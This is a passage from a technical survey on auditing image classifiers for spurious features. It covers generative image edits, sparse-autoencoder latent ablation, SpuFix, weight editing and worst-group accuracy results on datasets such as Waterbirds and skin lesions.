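The studies also tested different models. Singla and colleagues list no ConvNeXt among their 42 models, and the selection of photographs may have put ConvNeXt-L at a disadvantage. The ViT-B has no advantage over an ordinary ResNet-50 (0.850 against 0.851). Among networks trained only on ImageNet-1k, transformers scored between 0.850 and 0.882, and ordinary convolutional networks between 0.748 and 0.867. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that transformers have no strong advantage. Neither result refutes the other or supports a general ranking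 of the two architectures.

The test also matters for CLIP. Zero-shot CLIP transformers had the lowest scores in the noise test, but Dreyer and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP, which matches images to class names, is more robust to a dataset's spurious correlations than a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors. Training on ImageNet's labels can teach a classifier to treat feeders as evidence of hummingbirds, and zero-shot CLIP skips that training.

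Real photographs also avoid errors that come from removing the object artificially. Hosseini and colleagues measured these errors on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects. On real photographs with the cue but no object, Qwen2-VL wrongly reported the object 13.5% of the time. When the researchers instead deleted the object's patches from photographs, the rate was 35.3%. Without the cue, the rates were 1.8% on real photographs without the object and 15.1% after deletion. The researchers attribute the higher rates after deletion to the edited images being unlike the model's training images, though the shape of the gap may also have revealed which object was removed.

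### Editing images with generative models

Real photographs differ in many ways besides the suspected feature, and some combinations of feature and object are hard to find. A generative model can add the feature to an existing picture, so an auditor can compare the same scene with and without it.

Neuhaus and colleagues used a diffusion model to try to add the spurious feature to a picture without adding the object. At each step, they steered the picture towards a higher value of the spurious component and a higher probability of the class, while keeping it close to the original. For "freight car", the edit added graffiti but no part of a freight car, and the robust classifier changed its prediction to "freight car" with high confidence. This is weaker evidence than a photograph of graffiti, because the same classifier guided the edit. Testing the edited picture on a classifier that did not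 guide the edit would be fairer.

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tests chest X-ray classifiers on edited images. The suspected spurious feature is a second disease. Patients with one finding often have others, so a classifier may learn to treat any sign of illness as evidence for every disease. RoentMod combines a generator trained on X-rays with a general method for editing an existing image to match a text prompt, such as "right upper lobe mass".

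The researchers took scans with no findings and made six edited versions of each, adding a different condition every time. They ran four existing classifiers on the original and edited scans. If a classifier recognized each disease by its own signs, adding a lung mass would raise only the score for lung masses. In all four, adding one condition changed the predictions for the others. The effect was smallest in Ark+, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for all the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points.

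This conclusion depends on the edit adding nothing else. Two radiology readers each checked 400 edited scans without knowing the prompts. They judged about 93% realistic and found the requested condition in 89% to 99% for the six conditions used in the test. But for most prompts that did not ask for an enlarged heart, they also saw one in 35% to 50% of the scans. For the pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) prompt, they saw one in 92%, which is medically plausible because heart failure often causes both.

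A classifier that gives a higher score for an enlarged heart after such an edit may therefore be right. The higher hernia scores are better evidence of a shortcut, because the editor seldom added medically unrelated conditions other than enlarged hearts. Two of the models also tended to predict edema whichever condition the researchers added. This could be a shortcut, but the editor sometimes added edema by accident. Cooke and colleagues also acknowledge that edited scans may contain changes too subtle for a person to see. The readers saw no real scans, so we don't know how many they would have judged realistic.

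A sham edit can distinguish between these explanations. The auditor runs the original scan through the same editor with a prompt for a normal X-ray, then compares the scan with the added disease to this version instead of the original. Any trace that the editor leaves on every image then appears in both. Readers should also record every condition they see, so that the auditor can exclude scans where the editor added a condition by accident.

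Editors of ordinary photographs make unintended changes too. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, used two recent editors, FLUX.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Image, and checked each edit automatically. A detector and a segmentation model outline the region $M$ that should change. After aligning the two pictures, the program sets $\Delta(p)$ to 1 for each pixel $p$ that differs noticeably and to 0 otherwise, and computes

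$$r_{\mathrm{in}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{p\in M}\Delta(p), \qquad r_{\mathrm{out}} = \frac{1}{|\overline{M}|}\sum_{p\notin M}\Delta(p).$$

An edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside the region change and fewer than 30% of those outside it do. Ding and colleagues retry each failed edit once and discard it if it fails again. About 20% of failed edits pass on the retry.

The 30% limit is too loose for an audit of spurious features, because an edit could pass after changing more than a quarter of the background. A stricter limit would help, but a small change can matter more than a large one. If an editor removes a hummingbird from a photograph but leaves its beak at the feeder, the edit may change almost no pixels outside the region, but "hummingbird" is still a reasonable answer. Two people should therefore check edited pictures for traces of the object, just as they would real photographs.

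## Suppressing the feature inside the network

Editing a photograph changes everything the classifier computes from the edited region. To isolate one feature, an auditor can instead remove it from the network's activations, a method called ablation. Published results range from almost no effect to large gains in accuracy. Much of the difference comes from which features the researchers removed and which images they tested.

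### How to ablate a latent

For a latent $l$ with direction $d_l$, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the image through the classifier as far as the autoencoder's layer, which gives the activation vector $h$.
2. Encode $h$ into latent activations $z$ and set $z_l$ to zero.
3. Decode the result. Since the decoder is linear, this gives the usual reconstruction $\hat h$ minus the latent's share, $\hat h - z_l d_l$.
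4. Continue the forward pass from there and record the logits.

Comparing these logits with those of the untouched network would be misleading, because the reconstruction itself changes them a little. Sharma therefore compares them with a run that encodes and decodes without suppressing anything:

$$\Delta_l = f_k(\hat h) - f_k(\hat h - z_l d_l).$$

Stevens and colleagues avoid the problem by adding the reconstruction error back after the edit:

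$$h' = (h - \hat h) + (\hat h - z_l d_l) = h - z_l d_l .$$

The untouched network is then the right baseline.

If the rest of the network is linear, both versions lower the logit by $z_l\, w_k^{\top} d_l$, the same contribution used to rank the latents. Ablating a latent just before the final layer can then show whether the prediction changes, but it does not independently test the ranking. Ablation in earlier layers is more informative because later layers may amplify the effect of removing the latent or compensate for it.

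A second control is to suppress a random latent, preferably one that is about as active in the same image as the suspected latent. If the random latent is inactive, the control is weak because setting it to zero changes nothing.

Zero is also an unusual value for a latent that is active in almost every image. When Kim and colleagues removed groups of latents to test their account of a vision transformer, they replaced each latent with its median activation over the dataset. For a feeder latent, the median is zero because most photographs contain no feeder, so both methods give the same result.

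### Blurring and suppressing on the same aircraft

The aircraft study allows a direct comparison between disturbing a region and suppressing the latent active there. Sharma trained a small ConvNeXt to sort photographs cropped to the aircraft into 70 families, such as "Boeing 737", and it classified 92.2% of the test images correctly. The autoencoder explained 99.8% of the variance in the activations on the 7 by 7 grid.

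Sharma hand-picked eight of the 100 latents with the strongest peak activations. They respond mainly to aircraft parts such as landing gear, cabin windows, cockpits and the struts between a biplane's wings. Sharma tested each latent on the 50 test patches that activate it most, blurring either the patch alone or the 3 by 3 block of patches around it, and did the same at a random place in the image. In separate runs, Sharma set the latent to zero, either at its peak or over the whole grid. The table gives averages over the eight latents.

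| Change | Drop in the true class's logit | Drop in its lead over the strongest rival | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur the peak patch | 0.478 | 0.623 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random patch | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.5% |
| Blur 3 by 3 patches around the peak | 4.503 | 4.909 | 22.0% |
| Blur 3 by 3 patches at random | 1.074 | 1.106 | 4.5% |
| Zero the latent at its peak | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0% |
| Zero the latent everywhere | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0% |
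| Zero a random latent everywhere | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0% |

Blurring the larger region lowered the logit about 46 times as much as removing the latent from the entire image.

Sharma's explanation is that the evidence for an aircraft family is spread over many latents and places, so removing one latent has little effect. A second explanation is that the blur removes far more than one latent. The 3 by 3 block covers up to 18% of the picture, and all the other latents that respond to that part of the aircraft also lose their input.

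The figures for a single patch support the second explanation. Blurring the peak patch lowered the latent's activation there by 0.310 on average, while the wider blur lowered it by 1.578. The narrow blur therefore removed at most about a fifth of that activation. Yet it lowered the logit by 0.478, nearly five times as much as removing the latent everywhere did. If the effects roughly add up, at least four fifths of that drop came through something other than the latent.

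The two explanations are compatible. The blur may have such a large effect because it changes many latents that each carry a little of the evidence. An auditor could test this by suppressing more and more of the latents active in the blurred block, starting with those that contribute most, and counting how many it takes to match the blur's effect.

The two measurements can differ widely, as they do for the latent for flap track fairings, the pods under an airliner's wing. Blurring the block around its peak had the largest effect of all eight latents, lowering the logit by 5.846 and changing 54% of predictions. Suppressing the latent everywhere had the smallest effect, lowering the logit by 0.012.

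The comparison with random regions is also imperfect, because the latents peak mostly on the aircraft, whereas a random block in the same photograph may land on sky or runway. Part of the gap between 4.503 and 1.074 could arise because blurring an aircraft does more harm than blurring the sky. Restricting the random blocks to the aircraft would make the control fairer.

This study does not show that single latents never matter. Sharma chose the eight latents because they were recognizable and varied, and did not rank them by their contribution to the logit. They all come from one classifier, one layer and one autoencoder. The classifier was also confident on most of these images, since even an average loss of 4.909 points of lead changed only 22% of its predictions. A single latent would have to contribute several points to change many more predictions.

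### Cutting the contribution of spurious components

Neuhaus and colleagues suppress principal components instead of latents, and only those that people have marked as spurious. Their method, SpuFix, starts from the formula that writes the logit as the class average $\bar f_k$ plus one contribution $\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$ per component. With $\mathcal{S}_k$ for the spurious components of class $k$, the corrected logit is

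$$\hat f_k(x) = \bar f_k + \sum_{l \notin \mathcal{S}_k} \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \sum_{l \in \mathcal{S}_k} \min\big(\alpha_l^{(k)}(x),\, 0\big).$$

The formula removes a component's contribution to the logit when it is positive and keeps it when it is negative, because a negative value indicates something other than a feeder. It needs no retraining or new labels.

SpuFix does not completely remove the feeder's influence, because $\alpha$ measures the difference from the class average. In the earlier invented example, a feeder neuron adds 3 to the logit in 15% of the hummingbird images, or 0.45 on average. In a photograph with a feeder, the neuron adds 2.55 more than that average, so SpuFix subtracts 2.55 and leaves 0.45.

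To correct another classifier, Neuhaus and colleagues first find the direction in it that matches each spurious component. These directions can overlap, so subtracting along each one separately would remove the shared part twice. SpuFix avoids this by writing the image's deviation from the class mean as a combination of the directions, then removing the positive parts.

They measured the result with the mean AUC on Spurious ImageNet, where 1 is a perfect score.

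| Classifier | Mean AUC before | Mean AUC after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 used for the search | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| Singla and Feizi's robust ResNet-50 | 0.651 | 0.764 | 57.9% | 57.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.859 | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| ViT-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 0.917 | 0.925 | 86.0% | 85.9% |

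The test favours the first network because the researchers chose the photographs using the same $\alpha$ values that SpuFix cuts. But this probably explains little of the gain, since they did not use the second robust network to choose the photographs, and it improved nearly as much.

The ordinary classifiers improved much less. For the first ViT-B, the correction closed 6% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 36% for the first robust network. Either most of the spurious evidence in these classifiers lies outside the matched directions, or they make errors on these photographs for other reasons. The table doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that using a component found in one network to correct another works only partly.

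### Suppressing one latent per class

Kim and colleagues had more success inside an ordinary vision transformer. They had traced a spurious latent from a single photograph in each of seven ImageNet classes, such as the graffiti latent in "freight car", and they suppressed these latents. The mean AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.8%. SpuFix reached a mean AUC of 0.917 in the same comparison, but it uses all the training images of a class.

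This seems to contradict the aircraft study, where suppressing one latent changed nothing. One difference is the choice of latent, since Kim and colleagues selected theirs by its effect on the class score. Another is what the test images contain. The invented hummingbird classifier, which adds 3 for plumage and 4 for a feeder against a rival's 2.5, shows why this matters:

| Photograph | Logit before | Logit with the feeder feature suppressed |
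|---|---|---|
| Bird at a feeder | 7 (hummingbird) | 3 (hummingbird) |
| Empty feeder | 4 (hummingbird) | 0 (another class) |

Suppressing the feature changes the prediction only for the photograph of the empty feeder. Sharma tested only photographs that show the whole aircraft, where other evidence can be enough to produce the same prediction. An auditor who suspects a harmful feature should run the ablation both on photographs that show the feature without the object and on photographs that show the two together, and record the change in logits for each kind.

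### Predicting which label comes next

A correct description of a latent should let us predict what the classifier will answer when that latent is suppressed. Stevens and colleagues use this to test their interpretations. They trained an autoencoder with 24,576 latents on a late layer of CLIP, and a linear classifier on CLIP's output that recognizes 200 bird species with 79.9% accuracy. A user marks part of a photograph, sees which latents are most active there and which other images activate them, guesses what a latent represents, and then suppresses it.

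| Species in the photograph | Latent suppressed | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | Blue feathers | Clark's nutcracker |
| Tropical kingbird | Yellow feathers | Gray kingbird |
| Canada warbler | Dark "necklace" on the chest | Wilson's warbler |
| Purple finch | Red feathers | Field sparrow |

In each case the newly predicted species resembles the original one but lacks the suppressed trait. This is better evidence than a changed prediction alone, because any large enough disturbance can change a label, but a random one would seldom change it from the tropical kingbird to the kingbird with a gray chest.

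A similar test used a network that labels every patch of a scene. Suppressing a latent for sand in all patches at once changed the sandy area's labels to "earth, ground" and "water" and barely affected the labels elsewhere. Suppressing a latent for cars also removed the label for a van, so "car" was too narrow a name for the latent.

Stevens and colleagues chose these examples by hand and give no success rate over a larger set, so they show that such tests can work but not how often. Their interface also lets users raise or lower a latent's value. An auditor should not lower it below zero, because a latent that follows a ReLU is never negative on a real image.

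The same idea applies to a suspected spurious feature. If a latent represents only graffiti, suppressing it on a photograph of a graffiti-covered wall should lower the "freight car" score and leave a class such as "stone wall" ranked highest. Suppressing it on a freight car without graffiti should change nothing. Writing down both predictions before the test makes it harder to explain away a surprising result.

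### Editing the weights

Flovik makes the suppression permanent by changing the final layer's weights. With $d_{lj}$ for entry $j$ of the latent's direction and $s$ for the strength of the edit, the new weight of neuron $j$ for class $k$ is

$$w'_{kj} = w_{kj}\,\max\big(0,\; 1 - s\,|d_{lj}|\big).$$

The edit shrinks a neuron's weights more when the neuron contributes more to the latent's direction. Changing the minus sign to a plus strengthens the latent instead.

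The weight edit shrinks the neurons' influence in every image, even when they are responding to other features, whereas ablation subtracts $z_l d_l$ and so has no effect on images in which the latent is inactive.

#### The critical suppression threshold

To measure how much a class relies on a latent, Flovik asks how strong the edit must be to bring the class's logit to zero. Leaving out the constant $b_k$, the logit after the edit is

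$$f_k(s) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x)\,\max\big(0,\; 1 - s\,|d_{lj}|\big).$$

As long as $s$ is below $1/|d_{lj}|$ for every neuron, no weight has reached zero and the maximum can go. The logit then falls in a straight line:

$$f_k(s) = f_k(0) - s\,R_k(x), \qquad R_k(x) = \sum_j |d_{lj}|\,w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x).$$

Setting this to zero gives the critical threshold

$$s_{\mathrm{crit}} = \frac{f_k(0)}{R_k(x)} .$$

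Both $f_k(0)$ and $R_k(x)$ must be positive. A low threshold means a weak edit is enough, so the class depends heavily on the neurons behind the latent.

The invented network with neurons for plumage, flowers and foliage shows how the threshold works and where it fails. In an average hummingbird image, the three neurons add 3.0, 1.5 and 0.3 to the "hummingbird" logit, for a total of 4.8. They add −2.0, 2.1 and 0.6 to the "bee" logit, for a total of 0.7. The latent's direction has components of 0.6 on plumage, 0.8 on flowers and 0 on foliage. So $R_k = 0.6 \times 3.0 + 0.8 \times 1.5 = 3.0$, and the formula gives a threshold of $4.8 / 3.0 = 1.6$.

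| Strength $s$ | Plumage weights multiplied by | Flower weights multiplied by | "Hummingbird" logit | "Bee" logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4.80 | 0.70 |
| 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 0.22 |
| 1.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.05 | 0.10 |
| 1.57 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 1.67 or more | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The straight line is valid only up to a strength of 1.25, where the flower weights reach zero. The true logit never reaches zero, because the foliage neuron is not part of the latent and keeps its value of 0.3. Flovik also solves the exact equation numerically and excludes images like this one, where the logit never crosses zero. The prediction nevertheless changes at a strength of about 1.57, when "bee" overtakes "hummingbird".

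A logit of zero has no special meaning for a prediction, so the strength at which the class loses its lead is a more useful threshold. In the straight-line range, the lead over class $b$ disappears at

$$s_{\mathrm{flip}} = \frac{f_k(0) - f_b(0)}{R_k(x) - R_b(x)} ,$$

with the constants $b_k$ and $b_b$ added back to the logits in the numerator.

Flovik compared the threshold with the strength at which accuracy on the class fell to 50%. The two values agreed well for a ResNet-18, so the published threshold is usable for that network. It is unreliable for a vision transformer, where the straight-line condition failed in most cases and predictions changed well before the logit reached zero.

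#### What the edits changed

In the photograph with both a church and a golf ball, either weakening the church latent or strengthening the golf-ball latent changed the prediction from "church" to "golf ball". The curves of accuracy against strength were almost the same across ten separately trained autoencoders.

Successfully disabling a class is only weak evidence that the autoencoder found the right feature. Flovik got about the same result by changing the weights using a single church image and no autoencoder, and also by shifting activations at run time. With only ten classes, a latent that dominates one class is also nearly a detector of the class itself.

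A latent shared between classes is a better model for an audit. One such latent responded to tower shapes in images of churches and of old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Weakening it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, probably because the network can also recognize churches by features such as steeples and stained glass. Accuracy on chain saws rose slightly, so the latent had been counting against that class. Tests of a suppressed feature should therefore cover all classes, not only the suspect one.

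### Removing many latents at once

When a spurious cue is spread over several latents, the obvious remedy is to remove them together. Two studies from 2026 did this and reported worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of class and cue where the classifier does worst, such as water birds on land.

The method in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, 2026) needs a few images labelled with both the class and the cue. It correlates each latent's activation with the presence of the cue, sets the 1% of latents with the highest correlations to zero, and passes the reconstruction to the unchanged final layer. The two datasets are Waterbirds and a set of skin lesion images. In the skin lesion training data, half of the benign lesions appear with a coloured bandage, but only 0.5% of the malignant ones do.

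Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, use CLIP-type zero-shot models and no labelled images. Their main method needs only a name for the cue, such as "water background". It searches for latents whose directions are similar to the name's vector and that are more active in images the model matches to that name.

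| Study | Model | Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahsan and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Waterbirds | 67.9% | 83.3% |
| Ahsan and colleagues | AlexNet | Waterbirds | 20.2% | 41.2% |
| Ahsan and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Skin lesions | 33.5% | 74.9% |
| Ahsan and colleagues | AlexNet | Skin lesions | 38.6% | 52.8% |
| Yalavarthi and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds | 31.9% | 68.7% |
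| Yalavarthi and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Waterbirds | 41.4% | 52.8% |
| Yalavarthi and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Celebrity hair colour | 73.4% | 85.2% |
| Yalavarthi and colleagues | BiomedCLIP | Skin lesions | 42.2% | 68.4% |

Ahsan and colleagues got their figures using 25 labelled images per group, or 100 in all. With ResNet-50, results were nearly as good when they had labels for only one class, such as benign lesions with and without bandages. That is useful in medicine, where malignant lesions with a bandage may be too rare to collect.

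The AlexNet result on Waterbirds is much weaker, at 41.2%. Retraining only the final layer on the same 100 images gave 58.4%. With more labels, the gap to the best competing method grew.

It is also unclear how many of the suppressed latents represented the cue. When Ahsan and colleagues suppressed latents in ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, accuracy rose sharply with the first few and then stayed level until they had suppressed more than 70% of all latents. They count this as an advantage because the share needs no precise tuning, but it is a drawback for an audit, since a result that is the same for 1% and 70% of the latents cannot show that any particular latent is spurious.

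In SHIFT, a 2024 method for language models, people likewise inspect the latents that matter most to a text classifier and suppress those irrelevant to the task, such as latents for gender in a classifier of professions. Critics showed that its test was too easy, because deleting gendered words from the training texts removed most of the bias without any autoencoder. Coloured bandages and pasted backgrounds may be similarly easy tests, so it is worth checking whether covering the cue in the training images works as well as suppressing the feature.

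#### Zeroing latents or removing their directions

Yalavarthi and colleagues found that setting the chosen latents to zero worked much less well than removing their directions from the image's vector altogether. The case of one latent shows the difference. With a direction $d_l$ of length 1, and leaving out the autoencoder's constant, the part of the reconstruction $\hat h$ that lies along $d_l$ is

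$$d_l^{\top}\hat h = z_l + \sum_{m \ne l} z_m\, d_m^{\top} d_l .$$

Zeroing the latent removes only $z_l$. Removing the direction by orthogonal projection also removes what every other latent adds along it. If two latents with the same direction share the signal for water equally, zeroing one leaves half the signal, while projection removes all of it.

If a latent for webbed feet has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the water latent, projecting out the water latent also removes part of the evidence for webbed feet. To limit this damage, Yalavarthi and colleagues can remove only part of the water component, and they correct only images that seem likely to be affected. On Waterbirds, average accuracy for the larger CLIP model fell only from 83.7% to 82.6%.

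Zeroing is the cleaner way to test whether the classifier uses a particular latent. Projection is more informative for testing whether it uses a cue, however many latents represent that cue, provided that the auditor checks what else the projection removed.

#### When nobody has named the cue

DIAL+, a variant of the method, searches for unknown cues by ablating latents. It sets each latent to zero in turn and records which ones change an image's predicted class. It then counts how often each latent does this among images that look atypical of their predicted class, and removes the latents with the highest counts.

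With the larger CLIP model, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 69.2%, slightly above the version that was given the cue. With the smaller model, accuracy barely changed, from 41.4% to 42.3%. On skin lesions, it reached 65.5%. Nobody inspects the latents in this procedure, so an auditor who uses it should still check what each one responds to. A latent that often determines the prediction on unusual images may well represent part of the object.

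### When core and spurious information share the same features

Suppression assumes that the network represents the bird and the water separately. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2023) tests this assumption on Waterbirds under very favorable conditions for an auditor, including access to the background label of each training image and an outline of each bird.

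One experiment scored each neuron of a pretrained network by whether its evidence came mostly from the bird's pixels or from the background, then trained a new linear classifier on only the neurons that relied most on the bird. For ResNet-50, keeping the top 100 of 2,048 neurons raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. A classifier trained on balanced data reached 82.9%, so dropping neurons achieved only about a third of the possible gain. For DINOv2, dropping neurons made the results worse, probably because its neurons mix bird and background more evenly.

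The bird and background information could still be separated. Darbinyan and colleagues trained a linear autoencoder whose code has three parts. A classifier must be able to predict the bird from the first part and the background from the second, while the third holds any other information needed for reconstruction. A penalty discourages statistical dependence between the first two parts, and the training data contain equal numbers of each combination of bird and background. A classifier that used only the first part reached 78.7%, and 81.7% after a further reduction to 20 principal components.

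So the neurons mix the bird and the background, but a linear transformation can undo most of the mixing. Finding that transformation required labels for both. An ordinary sparse autoencoder is trained without labels, and nothing in its training objective favors separating a bird from its usual surroundings. If the two nearly always occur together, a single latent for "duck on water" may even fit the objective better, since it keeps fewer latents active. This could be one reason for the poor AlexNet result.

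An auditor can test for such mixing by suppressing the suspected latent on photographs that show the object without the cue, such as hummingbirds in flight with no feeder visible. If the latent encodes only the feeder, the "hummingbird" logit should hardly change. If the logit falls much more than it does when the auditor suppresses other, equally active latents, the latent also carries evidence about the bird, and calling it a feeder feature is wrong or incomplete.
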